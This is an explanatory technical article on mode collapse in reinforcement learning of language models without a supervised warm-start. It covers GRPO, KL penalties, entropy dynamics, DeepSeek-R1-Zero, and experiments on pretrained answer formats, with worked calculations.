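# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-start

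## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model, and what a supervised warm-start adds

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its responses on a few outputs even though many acceptable ones exist. It can happen during reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually run RL after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that RL can teach a model to reason without SFT, and others followed. Some of the resulting models had settled on a handful of outputs and no longer followed the prompt's formatting instructions. The lack of SFT may be to blame in some of these models, but "collapse" covers several different faults, and SFT may not affect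 them all in the same way.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and SFT

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Sampling one token after another produces a response, so the model defines a probability distribution over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. RL researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights.

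A base model has learned only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would, while an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained to follow instructions, answers that it is Paris. This difference affects how to interpret any experiment on collapse. If an instruction-tuned model ignores a format instruction after RL, training has probably destroyed some of its ability to follow instructions, but a base model that does the same may have had little of that ability to begin with.

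SFT is the usual way to turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The training set holds a target response $y^\star(x)$ for each prompt, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star(x)\mid x)\right],$$

the average negative log-probability of the target. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so SFT works token by token. As Lambert notes, it is the pretraining loss over again, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

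Fully minimizing the SFT loss would itself make a model's outputs narrower. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that an unconstrained policy would end with probability one on the target and zero on everything else. In practice, SFT normally stops short of that, and the training examples may be more varied than the model's earlier outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no inherent bias in SFT toward either collapse or over-dispersion. Whether a model's outputs were less or more diverse than the target depended on the model and the dataset.

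### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL method for this kind of training, and applied it to an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares responses to the same question with one another.

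For a question $q$, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A scorer gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

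Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. Lambert describes this inflation as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, and the lone correct rollout then gets +0.94. Lambert sees a drawback in that too, because a hard question with a single success may be the one worth learning from. If all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups.

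Every token in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage. The update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_i\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout and $\rho_i$ is how many times likelier the updated policy makes it than the policy that sampled it. Rollouts with positive advantage become more probable and the others less. Once $\rho_i$ has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction its advantage favours, the clip removes any further gain, so that one batch of lucky answers cannot push the policy very far.

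The term $D_i$ is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates it from each rollout as

$$D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1.$$

This is zero when both models give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.19 if the policy has doubled the probability and 0.31 if the policy has halved it.

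The strength of the penalty varies widely. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model trained. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the penalty to allow more exploration. What the penalty preserves also depends on the reference. After a warm-start (an SFT stage just before RL), the reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty helps preserve the format that model has learned. In an RL-only run, which has no SFT stage for the task, the reference is initially the starting model. If that is a base model, the penalty helps preserve the base model's behavior.

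DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL only, received the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for the right answer and a format reward for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags. The accuracy reward also depends on format, because a program can check a mathematical answer only if it appears in an expected place, such as a box at the end. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. R1-Zero's format reward also doesn't test whether the model follows the instruction to use tags. Every prompt used the same template, which requested the tags, so a policy that writes them whatever the prompt says earns as much as one that obeys the request.

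### Variety and instruction dependence

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "mode collapse" for a drop in the diversity of a model's samples after RL. Researchers usually track this with entropy. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first tokens of a response. The entropy of the next token is

$$\mathcal{H}_t=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t),$$

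and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the entropy of the policy as the average of $\mathcal{H}_t$ over tokens, responses and prompts. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99-to-1 choice 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RL run on a search agent in which entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

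Low entropy does not prove that training has damaged a model. A model that has found the right answer should assign it high probability, and even when the model is uncertain, varying its answers can be the wrong way to express that. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes". It is better for the assistant to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on RL for research agents, therefore counts a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising.

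More important here, entropy measures variety among samples for a single prompt. It does not register whether a different instruction would have produced different samples. That property is instruction dependence, and Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a standard identity from information theory to separate a broader version of it from variety. With $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the reasoning that the model writes,

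$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

$H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains once the input is fixed. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is how much information the reasoning contains about the input.

A toy example shows how much a policy's variety within a prompt can differ from its dependence on the prompt. Half of the prompts say "answer in English" and half say "answer in French". One policy has a single fixed reply in each language and always uses the requested language, so it has zero bits of variety within a prompt and one bit of dependence. Another policy ignores the instruction and picks between the same two replies with equal probability, which gives one bit of variety within a prompt and zero dependence. Total variety is one bit in both cases. Someone who monitored only within-prompt entropy would wrongly flag the first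 policy as collapsed and miss that the second ignores its instructions.

Wang and colleagues call the coin-tossing pattern "template collapse" and found that it can occur in agents with stable entropy. In one test, they identify which prompt in a batch makes each sample most probable and count how often it is the prompt that produced the sample. With 64 prompts, a policy that ignores its input would score 1.56%, which is chance. A related measure of how much outputs depend on inputs correlated moderately with final task performance (+0.39), while entropy measures correlated negatively (−0.11 to −0.14).

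But their $X$ is the whole input, including the question. A model can respond closely to the question and still ignore the format instruction, so a test of instruction dependence has to hold the question fixed and change only the instruction. Dierking and colleagues did this with cultural values instead of formats. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, which all followed such instructions well at first, to take one side in everyday dilemmas, such as the individualist side over the collectivist one. Then they explicitly asked for each side. Without an instruction, the models came to give the trained answer nearly every time. With more training, they increasingly gave it even when the prompt asked for the opposite. SFT alone produced both effects, as did RL from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization, which fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

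The two losses occurred together in those runs, but further training affected them differently. Dierking and colleagues trained the damaged models on a recognition task, which only required matching answers to views. The models regained much of their obedience, but their default answers stayed mostly the same.

### Stalling, narrowing and runaway randomness

When nearly all rollouts for a question earn the same reward, an RL run has little or no signal to learn from, but the model may still change. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied. As the variation fell, the part of the gradient that came from reward shrank, while the part that came from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed the same size. On the lowest-variation prompts, the KL and entropy terms supplied almost the whole update, and these terms do not depend on what the prompt says. Wang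 and colleagues attribute template collapse to this imbalance.

A run can also narrow too early. Success makes similar responses more frequent in the next group, entropy falls, and the policy stops trying alternatives. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this entropy collapse and also describes the opposite problem, entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise dominates the gradients. In bad cases the output becomes incoherent. The paper adds that existing techniques against collapse sometimes cause an explosion. *Long-MDR* intervenes only after a collapse, because extra pressure to explore can disrupt a run that is still healthy. It returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes from there with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

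A warm-start can help with stalling because a model that already produces some gradable, correct answers lets the scorer distinguish good answers from bad ones. The case that it reduces narrowing is weaker. SFT can establish a good format before RL settles on a bad one, but it can also cause narrowing.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

SFT normally came before RL, but DeepSeek suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what a model could discover. It therefore ran GRPO for 10,400 steps on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no SFT. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and the model began to check its own work and try other approaches. However, its responses were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek guesses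 that the mixing came from pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage it, since a correct answer between the correct tags earned full marks regardless of the language mix.

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a small SFT stage before RL. To build the dataset, it sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable responses, used the model DeepSeek-V3 to clean up the language, and had people check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports "thousands" of examples, which is inconsistent with Lambert's figure of more than 100,000. DeepSeek then ran RL with an added reward for keeping to one language, followed by SFT on about 800,000 examples and a final round of RL.

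DeepSeek calls the first batch of examples "cold-start data", and many papers now use "cold start" for any SFT stage before RL. Others use "cold-start RL" to mean the opposite, RL with no SFT before it. Using "warm-start" for the first case and "RL-only" for the second avoids this ambiguity.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. Both columns in the table below are percentages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length.

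| Model | Stage just completed | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL-only | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on the warm-start examples | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | first RL stage | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | second RL stage | 83.3 | 79.8 |

The scores of 46.6 and 71.7 come from a model trained with RL but no SFT and one trained with SFT but no RL, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the warm-start. R1-Zero and Dev2 are a better comparison because both went through RL. Dev2 scores 25 points higher on instruction following and 4 points lower on mathematics, but its RL also included the language reward, which may explain part of the difference. R1-Zero's score of 46.6 is also not evidence that RL made it worse at following instructions, since a base model may have done no better. DeepSeek says it added the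 warm-start mainly for product reasons, because users prefer reasoning they can follow, and does not present it as a cure for collapse.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a street-navigation task, using PPO rather than GRPO. They concluded that RL needs the SFT stage because SFT stabilises the model's output format, which then allows RL to improve the model. When they continued with SFT instead of RL, the model got worse at both tasks under changed rules, even though the prompt stated the new rules.

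## A two-format example worked by hand

Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in format A, but the model also knows format B. It uses A 70% of the time. Its answers are right 50% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, perhaps because B leaves more room for working. In either format, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RL will teach this model to ignore the requested format, even though the reward doesn't penalise using A. The calculation uses only these percentages, so it is the same for a base model and an instruction-tuned one.

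### The update when only correctness counts

Suppose 70 of 100 rollouts use format A and 30 use format B, with 35 of the A rollouts and 18 of the B rollouts right. The mean reward is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.94 and each wrong one −1.06. Format A accounts for about two-thirds of the right answers but three-quarters of the wrong ones. The advantages sum to −4.2 for A and +4.2 for B, so the update makes A less likely.

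To follow this over many updates, treat the choice of format as a single decision. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of format $a$ and $r(a)$ its average reward, so that $r(A)=0.5$ and $r(B)=0.6$. The policy stores a score $z(a)$, or logit, for each format, and $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{z(a)}$. One standard rule, the natural policy gradient, adds the advantage times a step size $\eta$ to each logit:

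$$z(a)\leftarrow z(a)+\eta\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),\qquad \bar r=0.53.$$

Exponentiating turns the addition into multiplication. The factor $e^{-\eta\bar r}$ is the same for both formats and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves

$$p_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}},\qquad \frac{p_{\text{new}}(B)}{p_{\text{new}}(A)}=\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}\,e^{0.1\eta}.$$

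With $\eta=1$, every update multiplies the odds of B by 1.105. The odds start at 0.43 to 1, pass 1 to 1 on the ninth update and reach 64 to 1 after fifty. Because the factor is constant, the odds keep growing. A smaller accuracy gap only slows this growth. With a gap of one percentage point instead of ten, reaching the same odds takes ten times as many updates.

Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits is slower, because it also multiplies each format's change by that format's current probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the log of the ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

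$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Here the advantages are −0.03 for A and +0.07 for B, so the log-odds of B rise at a rate of 0.042 instead of 0.1. The direction is the same.

### Where a KL penalty stops the drift

A KL penalty does halt it. With a reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$ and a coefficient $\beta$, the objective is

$$J(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

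Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the best policy by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

$$p^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes $p^*$ sum to one. The KL term vanishes only at $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the only optimum. It has the same form as the update without a penalty. In fact, $k$ updates of size $\eta$ from the reference land exactly on the optimum for $\beta=1/(k\eta)$, which means that one table can cover both cases.

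| Total update $k\eta$ | Equivalent $\beta$ | Odds of B to A | Use of format A | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.43 | 70% | 53.0% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.16 | 46% | 55.4% | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 16% | 58.4% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 64 | 1.5% | 59.8% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9,440 | 0.01% | 60.0% | 0.001 |

The entire loss of compliance raises accuracy by seven points. Entropy rises at first, as compliance falls from 70% to 50%, so an entropy monitor would not detect the problem.

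*DeepSeekMath* used the coefficient of 0.04. With the 0.001 that *DeepSeek-R1* used, the formula gives format A a probability of about $10^{-43}$, which no real run trains long enough to reach. However, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, about 0.5 here, which doubles the reward gap and has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Replacing the reference during training, as DeepSeek did, weakens the constraint further, because each new reference starts from the odds training has reached so far.

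The same formula has led researchers to opposite conclusions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because $p^*$ gives some probability to every option that the reference allows. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the objective's optimum is itself collapsed, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Both readings of the formula are correct, but a format with a probability of 0.01% appears about once in ten thousand responses, so the guarantee that its probability never reaches zero has little practical value.

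Instruction dependence shrinks as $\beta$ falls. Suppose a second prompt asks for B, the model initially responds to it with B 70% of the time, and the accuracies stay the same. Switching from the first prompt to the second initially lowers the use of format A by 40 points, from 70% to 30%. At $\beta=0.1$ the drop is 33 points, from 46% to 14%, and at $\beta=0.01$ it is less than a hundredth of a point. The model at $\beta=0.01$ almost always uses B under either prompt, so testing it only on requests for B would make it look as if it follows the instruction.

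This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model can choose its format but cannot get better at answering within a format. Dymetman's analysis instead allows the policy to reweight whole responses. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on correct answers, which keeps the relative frequencies of those answers. Correct answers in A made up 35% of the original responses and correct answers in B 18%, so the ideal policy would use format A $0.35/0.53=66\%$ of the time and never be wrong. Compliance would fall by four points instead of seventy. The drift to B is therefore a danger mainly when the model can switch formats more easily than it can learn to reason better in the requested one, which is plausible early in training. Experiments on models pretrained with known answer formats test whether real networks switch formats.

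### Paying for format A

Now add a bonus $w$ for using format A, so that its average reward is $0.5+w$, and apply the same formula.

| Bonus for A | Use of A at $\beta=0.1$ | Use of A at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 59% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 99.998% |
| 1 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

The break-even bonus for format A is 0.1, which equals B's accuracy advantage and leaves compliance at the original 70%. A smaller bonus slows the drift toward B without reversing it. R1-Zero's equally weighted format reward corresponds to a bonus of 1, ten times the break-even value. A grader that can read only format A has much the same effect without anyone intending it, because every answer in B earns zero. A's share then rises to 99.7% at $\beta=0.1$.

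As with R1-Zero's tags, a high compliance score would not show that the model's choice of format depends on the instruction. If the program adds 0.2 to the reward for format A whatever the prompt requests, then at $\beta=0.01$ a model asked for B also ends up using A 99.99% of the time. Training favours following the instruction only if the bonus depends on the requested format and the training prompts request different formats. Experiments on math problems with format constraints provide some measurements of how much format rewards help in practice.

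### Two formats with equal reward

If A and B are equally accurate, the exponentials cancel and their ratio stays at 70 to 30 for every value of $\beta$. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, this means that relaxing the penalty never makes the rarer of two equally good options more likely relative to the other. The multiplicative update also leaves the ratio unchanged. These results do not show that formats with equal reward are safe from collapse.

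They are not safe, because training works from samples. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove this for a bandit, a problem in which the policy makes one choice (an "arm") and gets an immediate reward. Their bandit has $K$ good arms that always give a reward of 1 and one bad arm that always gives 0, and the policy has a separate logit for each arm. They study a simplified GRPO and the older REINFORCE, which draws one sample at a time and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. With probability one, both algorithms end up putting all the policy's probability on a single good arm, provided there is no KL penalty and the step size is small enough.

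Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, 8 answer correctly in format A, 6 answer correctly in format B and 2 are wrong. The mean reward is 0.875, and every correct answer has an advantage of +0.38. The update applies this advantage eight times to A and only six times to B, so A's logit rises more, even though each correct answer in A was no better than one in B. This makes A more likely to lead in the next group, so the updates compound an early lead even if it arose by chance. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the same feedback occurs even without sampling noise. When two outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the more probable one increases its lead.

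In GRPO, the drift depends on the bad arm because a group of all-correct answers provides no learning signal. The drift therefore weakens as errors become rare. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, so it can't be used to predict how soon a run would narrow noticeably.

Dang and colleagues' second result adds a KL penalty towards the initial policy. If REINFORCE converges, the good arms keep their initial proportions relative to one another. This is because $r(k)-\beta\log\big(p(k)/p_0(k)\big)$ must be the same for every arm $k$ at a resting point, where $p_0$ is the initial policy. Good arms have equal rewards, so training must have scaled their probabilities by the same factor. The final policy is therefore exactly as diverse among good answers as the initial one. The result covers only REINFORCE and assumes convergence without proving it. If it carries over to language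 models, and a warm-start has already narrowed the range of good answers, the RL stage will keep that narrower range.

Sinha and colleagues propose breaking the feedback by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. On a grid with several equally good cells, ordinary GRPO converged on one of them despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered them all. Their method aims for probabilities proportional to reward. In the original example, that means 45% for A and 55% for B, whichever the prompt requests. The policy would have nearly maximal entropy but still ignore the instruction, so a method that restores variety can fail to improve instruction following.

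### The change in entropy, token by token

A real model doesn't choose a format in one step. It writes tokens, and each token's distribution sharpens or flattens a little with every update. Differentiating the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of one such distribution $\pi$ with respect to the logit of token $v$ gives $-\pi(v)\,[\log\pi(v)+\mathcal{H}]$. Multiplying by the change in each logit, $\Delta z(v)$, and adding up over the vocabulary gives

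$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big).$$

This is the covariance rule from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises those of unlikely ones. Under the natural policy gradient, $\Delta z$ is $\eta$ times the advantage. For the first step of the two-format example with $\eta=1$, the rule predicts an entropy rise of 0.018, close to the exact value of 0.017. Entropy rises because B, the favoured format, is still the rarer one. Once B has passed 50%, the same rewards make entropy fall.

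*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) locates the turning point for a single token: rewarding it raises entropy if its probability is below $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$ and lowers entropy if it is above. At the start of the example this threshold is 0.54, with B well below it at 0.3. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, set out the four combinations:

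| | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Entropy usually collapses, even though two of the four cells raise it, because a policy mostly samples its likely tokens. Likely tokens therefore dominate both the positive-advantage samples, where they lower entropy, and the negative-advantage samples, where they raise it.

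Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by removing one kind of token from the update in each of two runs. Entropy ended at 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens and at 0.884 without the positive-advantage tokens. It ended at 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the positive-advantage tokens largely determined the result. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was nearly the same in the two restricted runs (42.3% and 42.7%) and slightly higher with ordinary GRPO (45.0%).

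Clipping adds to the imbalance. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the objective stops encouraging further increases, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore limits rewarded but unlikely tokens, the ones that raise entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy ended at 0.539.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimates how much each sampled token raises or lowers entropy and compares the total increase with the total decrease. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decreases heavily outweighed the increases during the first 50 steps, while entropy dropped from about 0.25 to near zero. A version with one update per batch behaved almost identically, so reusing old rollouts was not the cause. The paper proposes strengthening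 the updates that raise entropy and weakening those that lower it so that the totals match. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, it multiplies the decreases by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, making both totals 1.5.

Studies disagree on how well the covariance rule predicts real training. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six RL methods, and the rule gave the right direction for entropy in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05 at best) between the covariance estimate and the true change, against about 0.4 for their own formula. The two tests used different inputs. Yu and colleagues computed the covariance over the full vocabulary from the differences between successive checkpoints, and once the logit changes are known, the rule follows almost entirely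 from calculus. Hao and colleagues had to predict the change during training, and they attribute the weak correlation to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the queries in a batch. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes a case in which the rule implies constant entropy but the measured entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping. The rule is better at explaining how a given change in logits affects entropy than at predicting which changes a run will produce.

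In Jin and colleagues' benchmarks, ordinary GRPO drove entropy down to 0.018 while the average score on the instruction-following test IF-Eval rose from 22.7% to 29.8%. But the model's chance of satisfying a prompt at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 70.4%, so it had fewer different ways of following instructions.

### Parameters shared across prompts

The two-format example treats each prompt as if it had its own logits, which is its largest simplification. The bandit theorem and the entropy-flow formula make similar assumptions. In a language model, all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the responses to others.

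Suppose that half of the training questions are algebra, where B is ten points more accurate, and half are geometry, where A is four points more accurate. Every prompt includes an instruction to use A, and the model begins at 70% compliance on both subjects. With separate logits and $\beta=0.01$, geometry would settle at 99.2% format A. If both subjects share a single preference, only the average difference in accuracy matters, and it favours B by three points. Format A then falls to 10% everywhere, including in geometry, where the switch lowers accuracy. Real networks lie between these extremes, since they can learn to treat subjects differently but do not start with a separate preference for each. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics also lowered entropy on non-mathematical prompts, though more slowly. This kind of carry-over could also increase compliance, if rewards for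 following format requests on some prompts affect the model's behaviour on the rest.

Sharing can also destroy variety among right answers. Dymetman built a small model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is rewarded when the last token equals the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right. The model's last token depends only on the second, so every first token shares the same rule for the ending. The easiest way to be right is to repeat one token. At $\beta=0.2$ the best policy found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one. The same model could represent less concentrated policies that were much closer to the ideal mix of right answers, but they were wrong more often. Even a model able to represent the ideal mix collapsed under gradient ascent when $\beta$ was small.

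The example also keeps the accuracies fixed at 50% and 60%. In training they change, and practice in the favoured format may widen its lead. Accuracy can also fall sharply, as it did in one of Yu and colleagues' runs on the 7B base model, which rewarded only the correctness of the answer in the final box. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the share of responses with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Responses ran on to the length limit. Nearly every rollout then scored zero, and the run stalled and never recovered.

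## Models pretrained on known answer formats: reinforcement learning keeps one

In the two-format example, RL moves a model toward whichever format gives more right answers. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on real networks. They pretrained models on several recognisable answer formats, ran RL with a reward for correctness alone, and counted how often each format appeared. One format usually took over, often within the first pass through the training questions. It was normally the format that had been most accurate before RL, but the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the hand calculation.

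### Three recognisable answer formats

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues pretrained nearly all of them on two collections of mathematical documents plus some combination of three question-and-answer datasets, some of which they repeated up to eight times.

| Dataset | Question-answer pairs | Format of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function that always has the same name |
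| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | prose with a boxed final answer |

A program labeled each response by searching it for the function name or the tags. It counted responses with neither as prose, so that category could also include responses in no particular format. These are base models, but their pretraining text included millions of solved exercises.

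For RL, Zhao and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If a model wrote code, they ran it to get the model's answer, so all three formats could earn the reward. Unless noted, the runs used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. GSM8K questions don't request a format, so the experiment measures variety among formats rather than how well a model follows instructions.

### The format that survived

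A 150M model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first epoch, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. Its chance of solving a question at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training.

RL can converge on a format that was in the minority after pretraining. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, a 150M model gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but RL still made it converge on TinyGSM's. This fits the two-format example, where a head start for the less accurate format delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. In a related case, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, 2025) pretrained models on a mixture in which long worked solutions were rare, and RL then made the responses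 longer and helped the models generalize.

With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format rather than the TinyGSM format, even though the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Overall accuracy dropped during the switch and again near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode but do not identify its cause. The two-format update cannot produce it. Errors in PPO's reward-predicting network are also an unlikely cause, since GRPO has no such network and training with it led to the same format. That leaves sampling noise, changes in each format's accuracy during training, and the effects of shared weights, which the experiment does not separate.

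The 1B models chose differently. On the mixture of all three datasets, the larger model converged on prose, although prose was initially its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. It ended up more accurate than the 150M model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger network is better able to solve problems in prose, while a small one relies on simple code. If so, the fixed accuracies in the hand calculation are the wrong thing to compare, and the winner depends partly on how much each format improves with practice. (For the 1B model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, *Echo Chamber* is inconsistent: the text says that prose won, and a figure caption says that the tagged code did.)

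RL can also keep more than one approach when different approaches work better on different questions. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gave an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a warm-start on arithmetic puzzles. Half of the puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, and half asked for the unknown starting number. The example solutions worked forwards or backwards at random. During GRPO, the model learned to choose its method by the kind of puzzle, working forwards on the first kind and backwards on the second, and it reached at least 95% accuracy on both. Models whose warm-start contained only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy overall. GSM8K questions may be too alike for RL to reward using different methods on different questions.

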